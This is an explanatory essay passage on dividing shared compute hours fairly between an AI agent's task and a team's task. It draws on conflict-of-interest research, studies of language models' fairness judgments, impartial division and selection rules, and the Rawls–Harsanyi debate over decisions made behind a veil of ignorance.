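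The researchers also asked whether conflicts were associated with how individuals voted. They simulated the vote of each member with a conflict 100,000 times, setting the chance of a favourable vote to the share of members without conflicts who had favoured the product at the same meeting. Members with ties to a competitor were expected to cast about 29.5 favourable votes, with a 95% interval of 23.5 to 34.5, but they cast 36. There was no significant difference for members with ties to the product's own maker, although only 11 meetings were available for that comparison.

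Oddly, people with money in a rival company were more likely to support the product. One explanation in the study is that people with financial ties of any kind tend to view the industry favourably. If so, members without ties may be unusually sceptical, and the simulation measures the difference between two attitudes. It uses the votes of members without conflicts as the reference point, which is reasonable if those members are a fair sample of well-informed opinion. Checking whether they are would require a record, separate from the votes, of which drugs deserved approval.

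Later evidence suggests that the type of tie matters. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* reports a 2014 study in *Milbank Quarterly* that found a bias towards the product's maker among members with financial ties only to that company, but not among those who also had ties to other companies. A rule that excludes both groups may remove many experts who would not have biased the vote, and their replacements will have opinions too.

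### Language models as stand-ins

In the compute case, the obvious stand-in is another language model with no task in the queue. It may have no financial ties, but it still has to judge what is fair, and its idea of fairness becomes the reference point.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared such judgments with those of 150 people. The participants imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items. They learned what each item was worth to them and which ones they would receive, then said whether they accepted their share or wanted to swap with another pirate. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions. Some divisions were proportional, meaning that each pirate got at least a quarter of the total value. Others gave the participant less than a quarter but met a weaker standard, the *maximin share*, which is the most a person could secure by sorting the items into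 four bundles and receiving the worst one.

The table shows how often each respondent accepted its share or declined to swap, which the researchers counted as judging the division fair.

| Respondent | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74% | 41% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 10% |
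| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | Under 1% |

People and models ranked the standards in the same order, but most models distinguished between them much more sharply. DeepSeek-70B's figures were close to the human ones, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the comparison, accepted every envy-free division and almost nothing below a proportional share.

The difference could matter in the compute case if the hours came in indivisible blocks. Suppose there are two equal blocks of fast hours and one block of slow hours. Giving the agent's task one fast block and the team's task the rest produces 40 and 80 points, up from the present 30 and 70. The agent's task gets its maximin share but less than half of the pool, so a stand-in as strict as GPT-5.6-Terra would probably reject this division. The only division that gives both tasks at least half assigns both fast blocks to the agent's task.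 That produces 80 and 60 points, which leaves the team 10 points worse off than now. Han and colleagues similarly warn that a model holding out for a stronger guarantee may refuse divisions that the people it represents would have accepted.

The wording of the question also affects which standard a model uses. The researchers had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When those three saw only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether it was worth an equal share of the total. When they saw every bundle and had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. DeepSeek-R1 judged 25% of divisions fair when asked whether its share was acceptable and 46% when offered a swap. Among people, the figure fell from 73% to 31%. Whoever writes the stand-in's instructions can therefore change its reference point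 without mentioning fairness.

None of the standards accounts for need, merit or prior disadvantage. A model that checks for an equal share will treat 50 points as what the team is owed even if the team paid 70% of the bill, unless its instructions say otherwise and it follows them. The study didn't test unequal claims. It also gave each model the role of someone receiving a share, and the researchers say impartial observers might judge differently. A model without a share might be less strict, or strict about something else.

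Bargaining games also give evidence of what models treat as a normal division. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in the ultimatum game, in which the responder can reject an offer. People offer about 40% of the money on average. Seven models offered close to half, three offered only 20% to 22%, one offered 60%, and one matched the human average. In the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, people give away about 28%. No model's average was statistically equivalent to that figure within a margin of five percentage points.

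If a stand-in imitated these offers, its division could depend on which side it treated as the proposer. A model that gives the responder 20% of each kind of hour would leave the agent's task with 80 points if the agent were the proposer and 20 if the team were. Only an offer of half gives the same result both ways. The offers don't translate directly into a neutral division, though, because the proposer wants to keep money and, in the ultimatum game, has to fear rejection. The models tested were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may behave differently.

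Bin Tareaf also tested whether models adjusted to a change in the fallback. Responders saw a fixed series of offers out of 100 points, first when rejection earned nothing and then when it earned 40. In the second version, a responder maximizing its points should reject anything below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning set its limit there. Another began rejecting offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the limit usually reported for people when rejection earns nothing. A third accepted every offer, including offers of 10. A stand-in like these might fail to adjust to a change in the team's fallback, even when given the number.

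### Whether models favour leaving things as they are

A stand-in may also prefer the default because choosing it feels like doing nothing. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on moral dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best overall result, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. The researchers found the same tendency in later studies, including one with everyday dilemmas from Reddit posts.

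They also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice. A comparison of models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely source of both biases.

The two biases would affect the compute case differently. Suppose a stand-in has to choose between the present 30/70 schedule and an equal split. Omission bias favours the present schedule however the question is worded. The effect of a bias towards "no" depends on the wording. If the question is whether to reassign the hours, "no" keeps the 30/70 schedule, but if it is whether to keep the present schedule, "no" leads to an equal split.

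The pirate experiment provides some evidence against a general preference for inaction, since keeping one's bundle was always an option. When a swap would benefit only the model, GPT-5.6-Terra made it 99% of the time, compared with 72% for people. It made 85% of the available mutually beneficial swaps, while people made 48%. DeepSeek-R1 was more reluctant to swap at the other pirate's expense, doing so 35% of the time. Omission bias in dilemmas about harm may not carry over to exchanges with a visible gain. A tendency to say "no" could explain some, but not all, of the models' strictness about acceptable shares, because GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free division.

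Neither study tested a model on the stand-in's job, which is deciding whether to change someone else's schedule. That job has features of both situations, because moving hours gives one task a visible gain and takes something from the other. The order of the options may matter too. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of two actions in a repeated cooperation game without changing any words or payoffs, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A stand-in this sensitive to order might keep the present schedule only because of where it appeared in the list.

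### Publishing the default in advance

Publishing the default before any dispute arises is a good reply to these worries. If the rules already specify what happens when the agent steps aside, the agent can't pick 30 or 50 to suit itself. Whoever writes the rule may not know which side it will help. The team can plan around it and object before losing any hours. Publishing the default takes the choice away from the party with most to gain in the particular case, though it doesn't make the default neutral.

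The protection is weaker if the agent can choose whether to step aside. An agent that cares only about its task will step aside when the default would give the task more than the agent's own decision would, so the task gets the larger of the two amounts.

For example, suppose the agent always splits the hours equally when it decides, and the published default is that present holdings continue. Its task holds 30% of each kind of hour in half of the months and 70% in the other half. The agent decides in the 30% months, which gives its task 50 points, and steps aside in the 70% months, so its task keeps 70. Its task averages 60 points and the team's averages 40. Someone who checked each month separately might find nothing wrong, because every decision was an equal split and every recusal followed the published rule.

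Judges can face a similar incentive. Suppose a Justice has a conflict and the other eight are evenly divided. A tie leaves the ruling below in force, so by stepping aside the Justice gives up only a precedent if they agree with that ruling, but loses the case if they disagree. Hume's example is Justice Elena Kagan, who faced calls to withdraw from the 2012 case on President Obama's health-care law because she had been the government's chief advocate before the Court when its lawyers began preparing the defence. Assuming nobody else changed sides, her withdrawal would have removed the fifth vote for upholding the requirement to buy insurance.

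Hume studied recusals from 1946 to 2010 and found that they followed the statute in some respects. Justices withdrew more often when business interests were before the Court, for instance, and when they had previously served as Solicitor General, the post Kagan had held. But they withdrew less often when a case was likely to be close or when taking part was likely to advance their policy goals. This is consistent with Justices considering the consequences of withdrawing, but it isn't conclusive. As Black and Epstein point out, nobody can observe when a Justice considered withdrawing but stayed. Conflicts might also be less common in close cases.

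Compulsory recusal would remove the agent's choice. If the agent had to step aside every month, its task would get an average of 50 points, with 30 in half of the months and 70 in the others. Somebody else would have to decide when a conflict existed, unless a formula automatically ignored each party's opinion of its own share. Even then, a default based on present holdings gives the agent a reason to acquire more hours before the recusal. If it can pick up another 10% of the hours of each kind on the last day of the month, it can step aside as required and keep 40 points instead of 30.

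## Formulas that ignore each party's opinion of its own share

Recusal removes a party's knowledge from the decision along with its interest. An agent that has shared machines with other tasks for months may know better than any stand-in how those tasks compare with one another, even if nobody should trust it to compare them with its own task. An *impartial rule* is meant to keep that knowledge by, in effect, recusing each party only from the question of how much it should get. Every party judges the others, and a formula turns their judgements into shares so that no party's report affects its own share.

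A formula that ignores each party's opinion of its own share can't work with two parties. Suppose a rule divides the whole pool between the agent's task and the team's task, and each side's share depends only on the other side's report. The shares add up to 100%, so the agent's report can't change the team's share without also changing the agent's own, which the rule doesn't allow. The same is true of the team's report. The rule therefore has to produce the same division whatever the two parties report. Somebody has to choose that division beforehand, whether it's 30/70 or 50/50, and that choice is a reference allocation.

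### Three parties

Now suppose a maintenance task joins the queue. The agent's task is party 1, the team's task is party 2 and the maintenance task is party 3.

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) set out the standard model in *Impartial division of a dollar*. Each party reports how much the others deserve relative to one another and says nothing about itself. The reports can reflect effort, need, prior rights or a mixture of these. De Clippel and his co-authors want a rule with two properties. *Impartiality* means that a party's report has no effect on its own share. *Consensus* means that if some division agrees with every report, the rule chooses that division.

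A party that cares only about its own share then gains nothing by lying or by thinking carefully before it reports, so the model relies on parties having honest opinions about each other and being willing to state them.

With three parties, each report is a single ratio:

- *a* is party 1's opinion of how many times as much party 2 deserves as party 3.
- *b* is party 2's opinion of how many times as much party 3 deserves as party 1.
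- *c* is party 3's opinion of how many times as much party 1 deserves as party 2.

The reports are consistent when *abc* = 1. De Clippel and colleagues prove that only one rule is both impartial and consensual. It gives the parties these fractions of the pool:

party 1: 1/(1 + *b* + 1/*c*)

party 2: 1/(1 + *c* + 1/*a*)

party 3: 1/(1 + *a* + 1/*b*)

The proof starts by replacing party 1's report with 1/(*bc*), the one value that makes the three reports consistent. Under any rule with both properties, impartiality means that this replacement can't change party 1's share. Since the reports now agree, consensus determines the whole division. Party 3 gets *b* times as much as party 1, and party 2 gets 1/*c* times as much, so party 1's share must be 1/(1 + *b* + 1/*c*). The same argument gives the other two shares.

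Suppose party 1 says that party 2 deserves twice as much as party 3, party 2 says that party 3 deserves twice as much as party 1, and party 3 says that party 1 deserves twice as much as party 2. No division can satisfy all three reports. To find party 1's share, we replace its report with the claim that party 3 deserves four times as much as party 2. The consistent division is then 2/7 for party 1, 1/7 for party 2 and 4/7 for party 3, so party 1 gets 2/7. By symmetry, the other two also get 2/7 each, which leaves 1/7 of the pool unallocated.

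### Who gets the residue

This leftover part is the *residue*. De Clippel and colleagues show that the three-party rule leaves one whenever the reports are inconsistent. If all three parties exaggerate around the circle by the same factor, the residue is 0.3% of the pool for a factor of 1.1, about 5% for 1.5, 14% for 2 and 73% for 10. Severe enough disagreement can waste almost the whole pool.

If one of the parties receives the residue, that party's report affects its own total. In the example, party 1 would end up with 3/7 of the pool, or 43%, if it received the residue. By saying that party 2 deserves ten times as much as party 3, instead of twice as much, it could increase the residue and raise its total to 59%. Splitting the residue equally weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since party 1 would get a third of the pool with its original report and 39% with the exaggerated one.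 Only one rule satisfies both impartiality and consensus, and it leaves a residue, so any rule that always gives the three parties the whole pool must violate at least one of these properties.

The leftover hours therefore can't go to any of the three parties. The machines could stand idle for a seventh of the month, or the hours could go to whoever runs them. That choice has to be made outside the procedure, like the choice of a default after a tied vote. An operator who keeps the leftover hours gains when the parties disagree, which would matter if the operator also wrote the task descriptions the parties base their reports on. If the three parties are sharing a bill instead of a benefit, the same formula leaves a seventh of it unpaid.

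De Clippel and colleagues point out one advantage of waste. Parties who can talk before reporting have a collective reason to agree, because they receive the whole pool only if they do. But they can agree on dishonest reports. Suppose party 1 thinks the other two deserve equal amounts, while parties 2 and 3 have secretly agreed to each say the other deserves ten times as much as party 1. Party 1 gets 1/21 of the pool, the others get 10/21 each, and there is no residue because the reports are consistent.

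Even when an impartial formula prevents a party from helping itself, two parties can still help each other. Carvalho and Larson (2013), in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, acknowledge that their rule for direct evaluations has this weakness, although it distributes the whole reward and no party can gain by lying alone. They say a second rule, in which parties predict how the group will evaluate somebody, resists collusion. In the compute case, the danger is greatest if two of the three parties are instances of the same agent, because they wouldn't need an agreement to help each other.

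### Four or more parties

With at least four parties, an impartial and consensual rule can distribute the whole pool, because every pair of parties has at least two outside judges. In a group of three, only party 1 can compare parties 2 and 3, so setting aside its report leaves too little information. A fourth party can make that comparison too.

De Clippel and colleagues use this extra judge to give the residue to someone inside the group. They split the pool into as many equal parts as there are parties and make a different party the *residual claimant* of each part, meaning that it receives whatever is left. For party 1's part, they discard party 1's report, use the remaining reports to estimate what fraction each other party should get, hand out those fractions, and give party 1 the rest. Party 1 can't influence the size of that residue because its report isn't used. It can't influence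 what it gets from the other parts either, because a party's own report never enters the estimate of its share.

For four parties, one version of the rule gives party 1

1/4 + (*T* − *T*′)/8.

Here *T* is the sum of six estimates of party 1's share. *T*′ is the sum of six estimates made without party 1's report, two for each of the other parties.

The formula begins with an equal share and then adjusts it, so it looks as though the equal split has returned as the reference allocation. But the quarter cancels when everyone agrees. Suppose all the reports are consistent with giving party 1 a fraction *x* of the pool. Then *T* is 6*x*, and *T*′ is 2(1 − *x*), because the other three shares add up to 1 − *x* and each appears twice. The formula becomes

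1/4 + (8*x* − 2)/8 = *x*.

If everyone agrees that party 1 should have 40%, it gets 40%. The equal split has no effect, and the reference allocation comes entirely from the parties' opinions.

An example with conflicting reports shows the effect of the quarter. The four parties are arranged in a circle, and each says that the next three, in order, deserve shares in the ratio 4:2:1. Party 1 says this about parties 2, 3 and 4, party 2 about parties 3, 4 and 1, and so on. When party 1 is the residual claimant, the estimates give 13.3% of its part to party 2, 20% to party 3 and 26.7% to party 4, and party 1 keeps the remaining 40%. Each party gets an average of 25% across the four equal parts.

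The parts don't have to be equal, however. If party 1 is the residual claimant for a larger part, the rule is still impartial, follows any consensus and distributes everything. The table shows the results for the same conflicting reports.

| Size of the parts | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter for each residual claimant | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% for party 1 and 10% for each of the others | 34% | 18% | 22% | 26% |
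| The whole pool for party 1 | 40% | 13.3% | 20% | 26.7% |

If the reports agreed, every row would show the same division. The equal parts are therefore a reference point that matters only when the parties disagree, and its influence grows with the disagreement. If each party replaced the ratio 4:2:1 with 100:10:1, the residue would rise from 40% of each part to about 85%, and the sizes of the parts would determine most of the result. De Clippel and colleagues also show that when the reports are close to some compromise division, the outcome is similarly close to it.

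The formula divides the residue equally because it is meant to ignore the parties' names. This again assumes equal claims, but only to the residue. A team that paid 70% of the bill might object that its payment should count there too. The other parties can already account for the payment in their reports, so giving the team a larger part of the residue would count it twice, but only to the extent that they disagree.

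The example also shows why a formula can't always follow every local agreement. Only parties 3 and 4 are allowed to compare parties 1 and 2, and both say that party 1 deserves twice as much as party 2. The parties allowed to judge the other pairs likewise agree that party 2 deserves twice as much as party 3, party 3 twice as much as party 4, and party 4 twice as much as party 1. No division could satisfy all four comparisons, because together they would require party 1 to get sixteen times its own share.

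### A single prize

Sometimes the parties can't share the pool. Suppose several tasks need exclusive use of one fast machine, and each nominates another task to receive it. Giving the machine to the task with the most nominations isn't impartial, because a party can improve its position by withholding a nomination from a close rival. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion*, by Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues, illustrates the problem with FIFA's award for the best men's footballer of 2021. Robert Lewandowski won with 48 votes, ahead of Lionel Messi with 44. Lewandowski had given one of his votes to Messi, who hadn't voted for him. The votes don't show why either man chose as he did, but under these rules Lewandowski reduced his own chance of winning by voting for Messi, while Messi improved his by not voting for Lewandowski.

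Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, propose a rule that sorts the parties into districts and names one party in advance as the default winner. A party becomes a local winner if a majority of its own district nominates it, not counting the default winner's ballot at this stage. A sole local winner gets the prize. If there are several, the prize goes to the one with the most nominations from parties that aren't local winners, and a fixed ranking of the districts breaks ties. If there are no local winners, the default winner gets the prize. The rule is impartial because a party can't help itself become a local winner, and local winners don't vote in the final comparison.

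For example, put tasks A, B, C and D in one district and E, F and G in the other, and make A the default winner. If C and D nominate B while E and G nominate F, then B and F are local winners with two outside nominations each, and A can decide between them. But if B, C and D nominate each other in a circle, and E, F and G do the same, no task has a majority in its district, so A wins even though nobody nominated it.

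Holzman and Moulin argue that this outcome should be rare if there are many districts and people tend to nominate someone from their own district. A scientific prize with a district for each field might meet both conditions. In a queue of seven tasks, the choice of A could often matter.

Holzman and Moulin also prove that no impartial rule for choosing one winner can guarantee both that a party nominated by everyone else wins and that a party with no nominations loses. So an impartial rule that gives every party some chance of winning, and never penalizes a party for receiving an extra nomination, must sometimes choose a winner whom nobody nominated. In their district rule, that winner is the default.

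Their other impossibility result concerns anonymous ballots, where the winner depends only on how many nominations each party receives. The only impartial rules are then constant, meaning that the same party wins however the parties vote. Intuitively, a party's ballot can't affect whether that party wins, and an anonymous count treats all ballots alike, so no ballot can affect whether any party wins.

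The proof first shows that under such a rule, whether a party wins can depend only on its own number of nominations. Suppose party *i* wins when everyone has one nomination, and party *j* wins under some other set of counts. Then there is a third set in which *i* has one nomination and *j* has the number with which it won. Both would have to win, which is impossible. Adding a secret ballot to an impartial rule therefore means the same party wins whatever the nominations, even though many people would regard the ballot as an extra safeguard against bias.

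If a rule may choose more than one winner, it can be impartial, reward a unanimous favourite and exclude anyone without a nomination. Tamura and Ohseto (2014) show this in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, using a rule called plurality with runners-up. With anonymous ballots, an impartial rule no longer has to be constant, but it still can't guarantee a prize to a unanimous favourite. Extra winners are easy to accommodate if the prize is a medal, but not if it is exclusive use of a machine.

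### Letting chance choose

Replacing the fixed default winner with a lottery removes the privileged party but not the conflict between the two guarantees. In *random dictatorship*, the party named on a randomly drawn ballot wins. The winner always has at least one nomination, and no party can increase its own chance of winning. But in a group of ten, a party nominated by all nine others wins only 90% of the time, because the ballot drawn might be its own. Holzman and Moulin prove that every impartial lottery that treats the parties alike and never chooses a party without a nomination gives a unanimous favourite exactly that probability of winning.

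Other lotteries do better on average by allowing some risk of an unsupported winner. Alon and colleagues proposed a simple one in 2011. It randomly divides the group into voters and candidates, then chooses the candidate with the most nominations from the voters. The most popular party becomes a candidate half the time, and on average half of its supporters become voters. The expected number of nominations for the winner is therefore at least a quarter of the maximum.

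Fischer and Klimm's *Optimal Impartial Selection* raises this guarantee to a half. Their rule puts the parties in random order and makes the first one the provisional winner. Each later party takes over if it has at least as many nominations from earlier parties as the provisional winner has, not counting the provisional winner's own ballot. A party's ballot can affect the result only after that party can no longer win, so it can't improve its own chances.

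No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the maximum, as an example with two parties shows. If they nominate each other and the rule treats them alike, each has at most a 50% chance of winning. If one then withdraws its nomination, it becomes the only party with a nomination, but its chance of winning can't change because the rule is impartial. The winner's expected number of nominations is therefore at most half, compared with a maximum of one.

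The guarantee improves when every party must make exactly one nomination. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, prove that the random-order rule guarantees two thirds of the maximum in this case. They also construct a slightly better rule, which guarantees about 66.9%, and show that no rule can guarantee more than about 72.4% for groups of every size.

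These worst cases involve very few nominations, so *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2019) measures the difference in nominations between the most popular party and the winner instead of the ratio. When each of *n* parties makes one nomination, the paper's random rule keeps the expected difference to the order of √*n*. The rule draws a small sample of parties, whose nominees from outside the sample become the candidates, and everyone else chooses between them.

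Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues later found a rule without randomness that keeps the winner within √(8n) nominations of the most popular party, where n is the number of parties. With 800 parties, the gap is at most 80 nominations, compared with up to 400 under an earlier rule by Holzman and Moulin, which chooses the default winner unless a party has a majority. With fewer than ten parties, the new bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

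The new rule may also choose nobody. The whole prize then becomes residue, and someone has to decide what happens to the idle machine. If parties can make as many nominations as they like, every rule without randomness fails completely in some situation. All the other parties nominate the same one, but the rule chooses either nobody or a party with no nominations.

A uniformly random order gives every party an equal chance of each position, so an equal chance replaces the fixed default as the reference point. A designer can also favour a party openly. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) use an outside prediction of the most popular party and place that party late in the order, where more of its nominations count. They suggest the prediction could come from an expert or from a language model that isn't taking part in the vote.

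If every party makes one nomination, putting the predicted party last guarantees the maximum when the prediction is right and half of the maximum when it is wrong. The random-order rule, which does not use the prediction, guarantees two thirds. The tradeoff is worse with unlimited nominations, where a rule that achieves 90% of the maximum when the prediction is right can guarantee only 10% when it is wrong. The outside model has become a partial stand-in, and its prediction affects the result more as the designer gives it more weight.

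Peer review shows another limit of impartiality. Fischer and Klimm describe a programme at the US National Science Foundation in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. The scheme was deliberately not impartial, because an applicant's chance of funding depended partly on how closely their reviews agreed with other people's. This gave applicants a reason to review carefully, but also to guess what others would say. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) notes that Merrifield and Saari, who proposed the original scheme for allocating telescope time, worried most that it would push decisions towards "conservative mediocrity". An impartial rule would remove the reward for conforming, but safe work will still win if all the reviewers sincerely prefer it.

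### Four rules in the laboratory

*Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem* (Gantner and Kerschbamer, 2016) tested the three-party rule in an experiment with more than 600 people. Subjects took a quiz and earned two, three or four points according to their rank among the people who answered the same questions. They were then put in groups of three with people who had answered different questions. Each group's pot was 12 plus the product of its members' points, so members with 2, 3 and 4 points shared a pot of 36. Members could see each other's points but couldn't easily tell who had really contributed most.

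Before learning any division rules, each subject said what division would be fair, and the answers favoured whoever gave them. In groups with a pot of 36, the average shares that the three members thought fair for themselves added up to 39.2, while the shares that others thought fair for them added up to 34.4. People with few points tended to propose equal shares for themselves, and people with many points tended to propose shares in proportion to points, so each side picked a defensible reference allocation that suited it.

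The groups then used several rules to divide real money.

| Rule | What each person reports | What happens when claims conflict | Amount paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Nash demand | Own claim | Everyone pays a fine of 1.1 times the excess | 71% to 80% |
| Impartial division | Ratio between the other two shares | Nobody gets the residue | Over 98% |
| Extended divide-the-dollar | All three shares | The least greedy person gets paid first | At least 97% |
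| Average division | All three shares | Everyone gets the average of the three proposals | 100% |

Under extended divide-the-dollar, a person's greed is the difference between their own claim and the average amount the other two assign to them. Gantner and Kerschbamer tested average division in additional sessions with 144 subjects.

The first rule's fines didn't restrain people enough to prevent large losses. Average division wasted nothing, but it rewarded exaggeration. In groups with a pot of 24, people with two points claimed an average of 14.2 for themselves, while their partners assigned them 4.2. Those who proposed a fair division lost money to those who didn't.

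Impartial division left less than 2% unassigned, compared with 1/7 in the worked example, probably mainly because subjects largely agreed about other people's shares. When two partners had equal points, about 90% of subjects assigned them equal shares. When the points differed, the median report matched their ratio exactly. This suggests that the formula worked well because subjects already shared a reference allocation, which they applied more readily to others than to themselves. The points on the screen made that allocation easy to find. People with no visible record of contributions might disagree more and leave more unassigned.

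Gantner and Kerschbamer also needed a standard for judging whether the results were fair, and used the subjects' earlier answers. They found that impartial division generally paid people less than they had thought fair for themselves and more than others had thought fair for them. They also asked subjects to rank the rules. Before seeing their payments, subjects ranked extended divide-the-dollar slightly above impartial division, perhaps because it let them state their own claims. After seeing them, most groups ranked the two about equally and put modified Nash demand last.

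The exceptions depended on what people had contributed. In the largest pot, people with the most points ranked impartial division first. In the middle-sized pot, people with the fewest points preferred extended divide-the-dollar. Under that rule, partners tended to understate what the highest contributor deserved, which made that person look greedier and so less likely to be paid in full. This left more money for everyone else.

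## Hiding from a decider which share is its own

Blinding still works with only two parties, when impartial formulas are no use. It stops the agent from steering hours towards its own task, but it doesn't settle what the agent should aim for instead, and there are several possible aims.

### The compute case without names

Suppose the agent sees the two tasks only as A and B, with the same points as before (80 for the fast hours and 20 for the slow ones on task A, 40 and 60 on task B). Task A belongs to the agent, but the agent thinks the two tasks are equally likely to be its own. It learns which one is only after dividing the hours.

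| What the blind agent aims at | Task A (the agent's) | Task B (the team's) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Largest smaller share | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Half of each kind of hour | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Present holdings | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Every hour for one task | 100 | 0 | 50 |

An agent that cares only about its own task and wants the best average result picks the first row. If it instead wants the best worst-case result, it picks the second, which moves a sixth of the fast hours from A to B. Blinding doesn't even rule out the last row, since an agent that enjoys gambling might accept an even chance of everything or nothing.

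The team can be confident that an agent in the first row didn't aim to get 80 points for itself. But a choice can favour the agent whatever its motive, so the team can fully trust the agent and still disagree about which division is neutral.

Removing the names may not blind the agent, either. An agent that remembers needing fast hours will recognize task A from its points. (Language models can sometimes recognize their own writing too, as the next section discusses.) Even if the agent is only 80% sure that A is its own task, it will give A every hour, just as a fully informed selfish agent would. Giving A the slow hours adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 points to its expected score, while giving them to B adds 0.2 × 60 = 12.

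The agent has to know what both tasks need without knowing what it needs itself. Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the best-known philosophical version of blinding, requires this kind of ignorance. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, people choose principles for their society without knowing their own status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. Such ignorance is harder to arrange for an agent with a memory than to assume in a thought experiment.

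### Why likelihood and scale act as one weight

Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that it is deciding for the team's task. If task A gets *u* points and task B gets *v*, the agent's expected score is

(1 − *q*)*u* + *qv*.

The fast hours should go to A if 80(1 − *q*) is greater than 40*q*, which is true when *q* is below 2/3. The slow hours should go to B if 60*q* is greater than 20(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above 1/4. For any *q* between these limits, maximizing the expected score produces the division of 80 and 60.

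If the agent thinks it is three times as likely to be the team as not, *q* is 3/4. The fast hours then add 20 points to its expected score if they go to A and 30 if they go to B. The slow hours add 5 points if they go to A and 45 if they go to B. Both add more when they go to B, so the agent gives B all the hours.

Tripling the team's points has the same effect when the chances are equal. The fast hours are then worth 80 to A and 120 to B, and the slow hours are worth 20 and 180, so giving any hour to B adds more to the total. In general, if we multiply the team's points by *s*, the agent compares (1 − *q*)*u* with *qsv*. The division depends only on the weight *qs*/(1 − *q*), which equals 3 in both examples. If we triple the team's points and make the agent think it is three times as likely to be A as B, the changes cancel and the division goes back to 80 and 60.

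An onlooker who sees the team receive everything therefore can't tell whether the agent expected to be the team or thought the team's points mattered more. Equal chances produce equal weights only on a scale that somebody has already chosen, so using them still involves a choice of weights.

A lopsided probability can also come from counting the parties differently. If three people work on the team's task, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of them or the agent, the chance that it is on the team's side is 3/4, so the team gets every hour. If the agent instead runs as four instances and the team counts once, the chance that task A is its own is 4/5, so A gets every hour.

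An agent that maximizes the smaller share can ignore *q*, but its choice still depends on the scale of the points. If the team's points triple, the slow hours alone are worth 180 to the team's task, and the agent's task has the smaller share even with all the fast hours. The smaller share is largest when the agent's task also gets half of the slow hours, which gives each task 90 points, or 30 for the team's task on the original scale. On that scale, tripling the team's points raises its task from 60 to 100 if the agent maximizes the total, but lowers it from 66.7 to 30 if the agent maximizes the smaller share. A team would therefore have to know a blind decider's aim to tell whether exaggerating its needs would help.

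### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed for years about which of these two aims a person behind a veil should have. Harsanyi thought that a moral judgement about society is the choice a rational person would make with an equal chance of being anyone in it. A rational person choosing between gambles multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the gamble with the highest sum. When every position has the same probability, that sum is the average level of welfare, and for a fixed number of people the highest average is also the highest total. On Harsanyi's view, the blind agent should therefore take an average of 70 points over a guaranteed 66.7.

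Harsanyi's main objection to protecting the worst-off position was that nobody could live by such a rule. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he imagined someone with a tedious job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to take a plane that might crash. If only the worst possible outcome counts, the person has to stay in New York, however good the new job and however safe the plane. Harsanyi argued that using this rule behind the veil of ignorance means treating it as almost certain that one will be the worst-off person.

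A blind agent doesn't have to love risk to prefer the division with the higher average. Suppose it is cautious, values each extra point less than the one before, and maximizes the average of the logarithms of the two scores. It then chooses the division with the largest product, which is again 80 and 60, as in Nash's formula with fallbacks of zero. Only a much more cautious agent would move towards 66.7 each.

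*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) uses the veil in a similar way to argue that automated decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, should be judged by a measure of social welfare. In one of its examples, judging only by equality means choosing an outcome that leaves almost everyone significantly worse off than an available alternative. Only one person would lose from switching to the alternative, and that loss would be less than 2%.

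### Rawls's argument for the worst off

Rawls denied that the people behind his veil have any basis for assigning equal chances to the positions they might occupy. Not knowing which position is yours is different from knowing that each is equally likely, and he thought a choice this important shouldn't depend on made-up odds. He thought preparing for the worst made sense when people can't estimate the odds, care little about getting more than the secure minimum, and face alternatives that could turn out intolerably. He didn't recommend it for every gamble, but he argued that choosing the basic rules of one's society comes close to meeting all three conditions.

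He also argued that people must be able to keep the agreement once they know their positions. Someone at the bottom of a society that maximizes the average may learn that they have less so that luckier people can have more. If society protects the worst-off position, anyone who ends up there can see that every alternative would have left somebody at least as badly off.

Equality is the explicit benchmark in this argument. Nobody behind the veil can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so the parties start from equality and allow inequalities that improve on it. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes Rawls's condition that these inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society".

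The compute case shows why Rawls needed that condition. Both tasks do better at 80 and 60 than under an equal split, but they also do better at 66.7 each, so comparing each division with the equal split doesn't settle which to choose. Rawls's condition selects 66.7 each, because moving from there to 80 and 60 would raise the agent's task by 13.3 points and lower the other task, which would then be the worse-off one, by 6.7.

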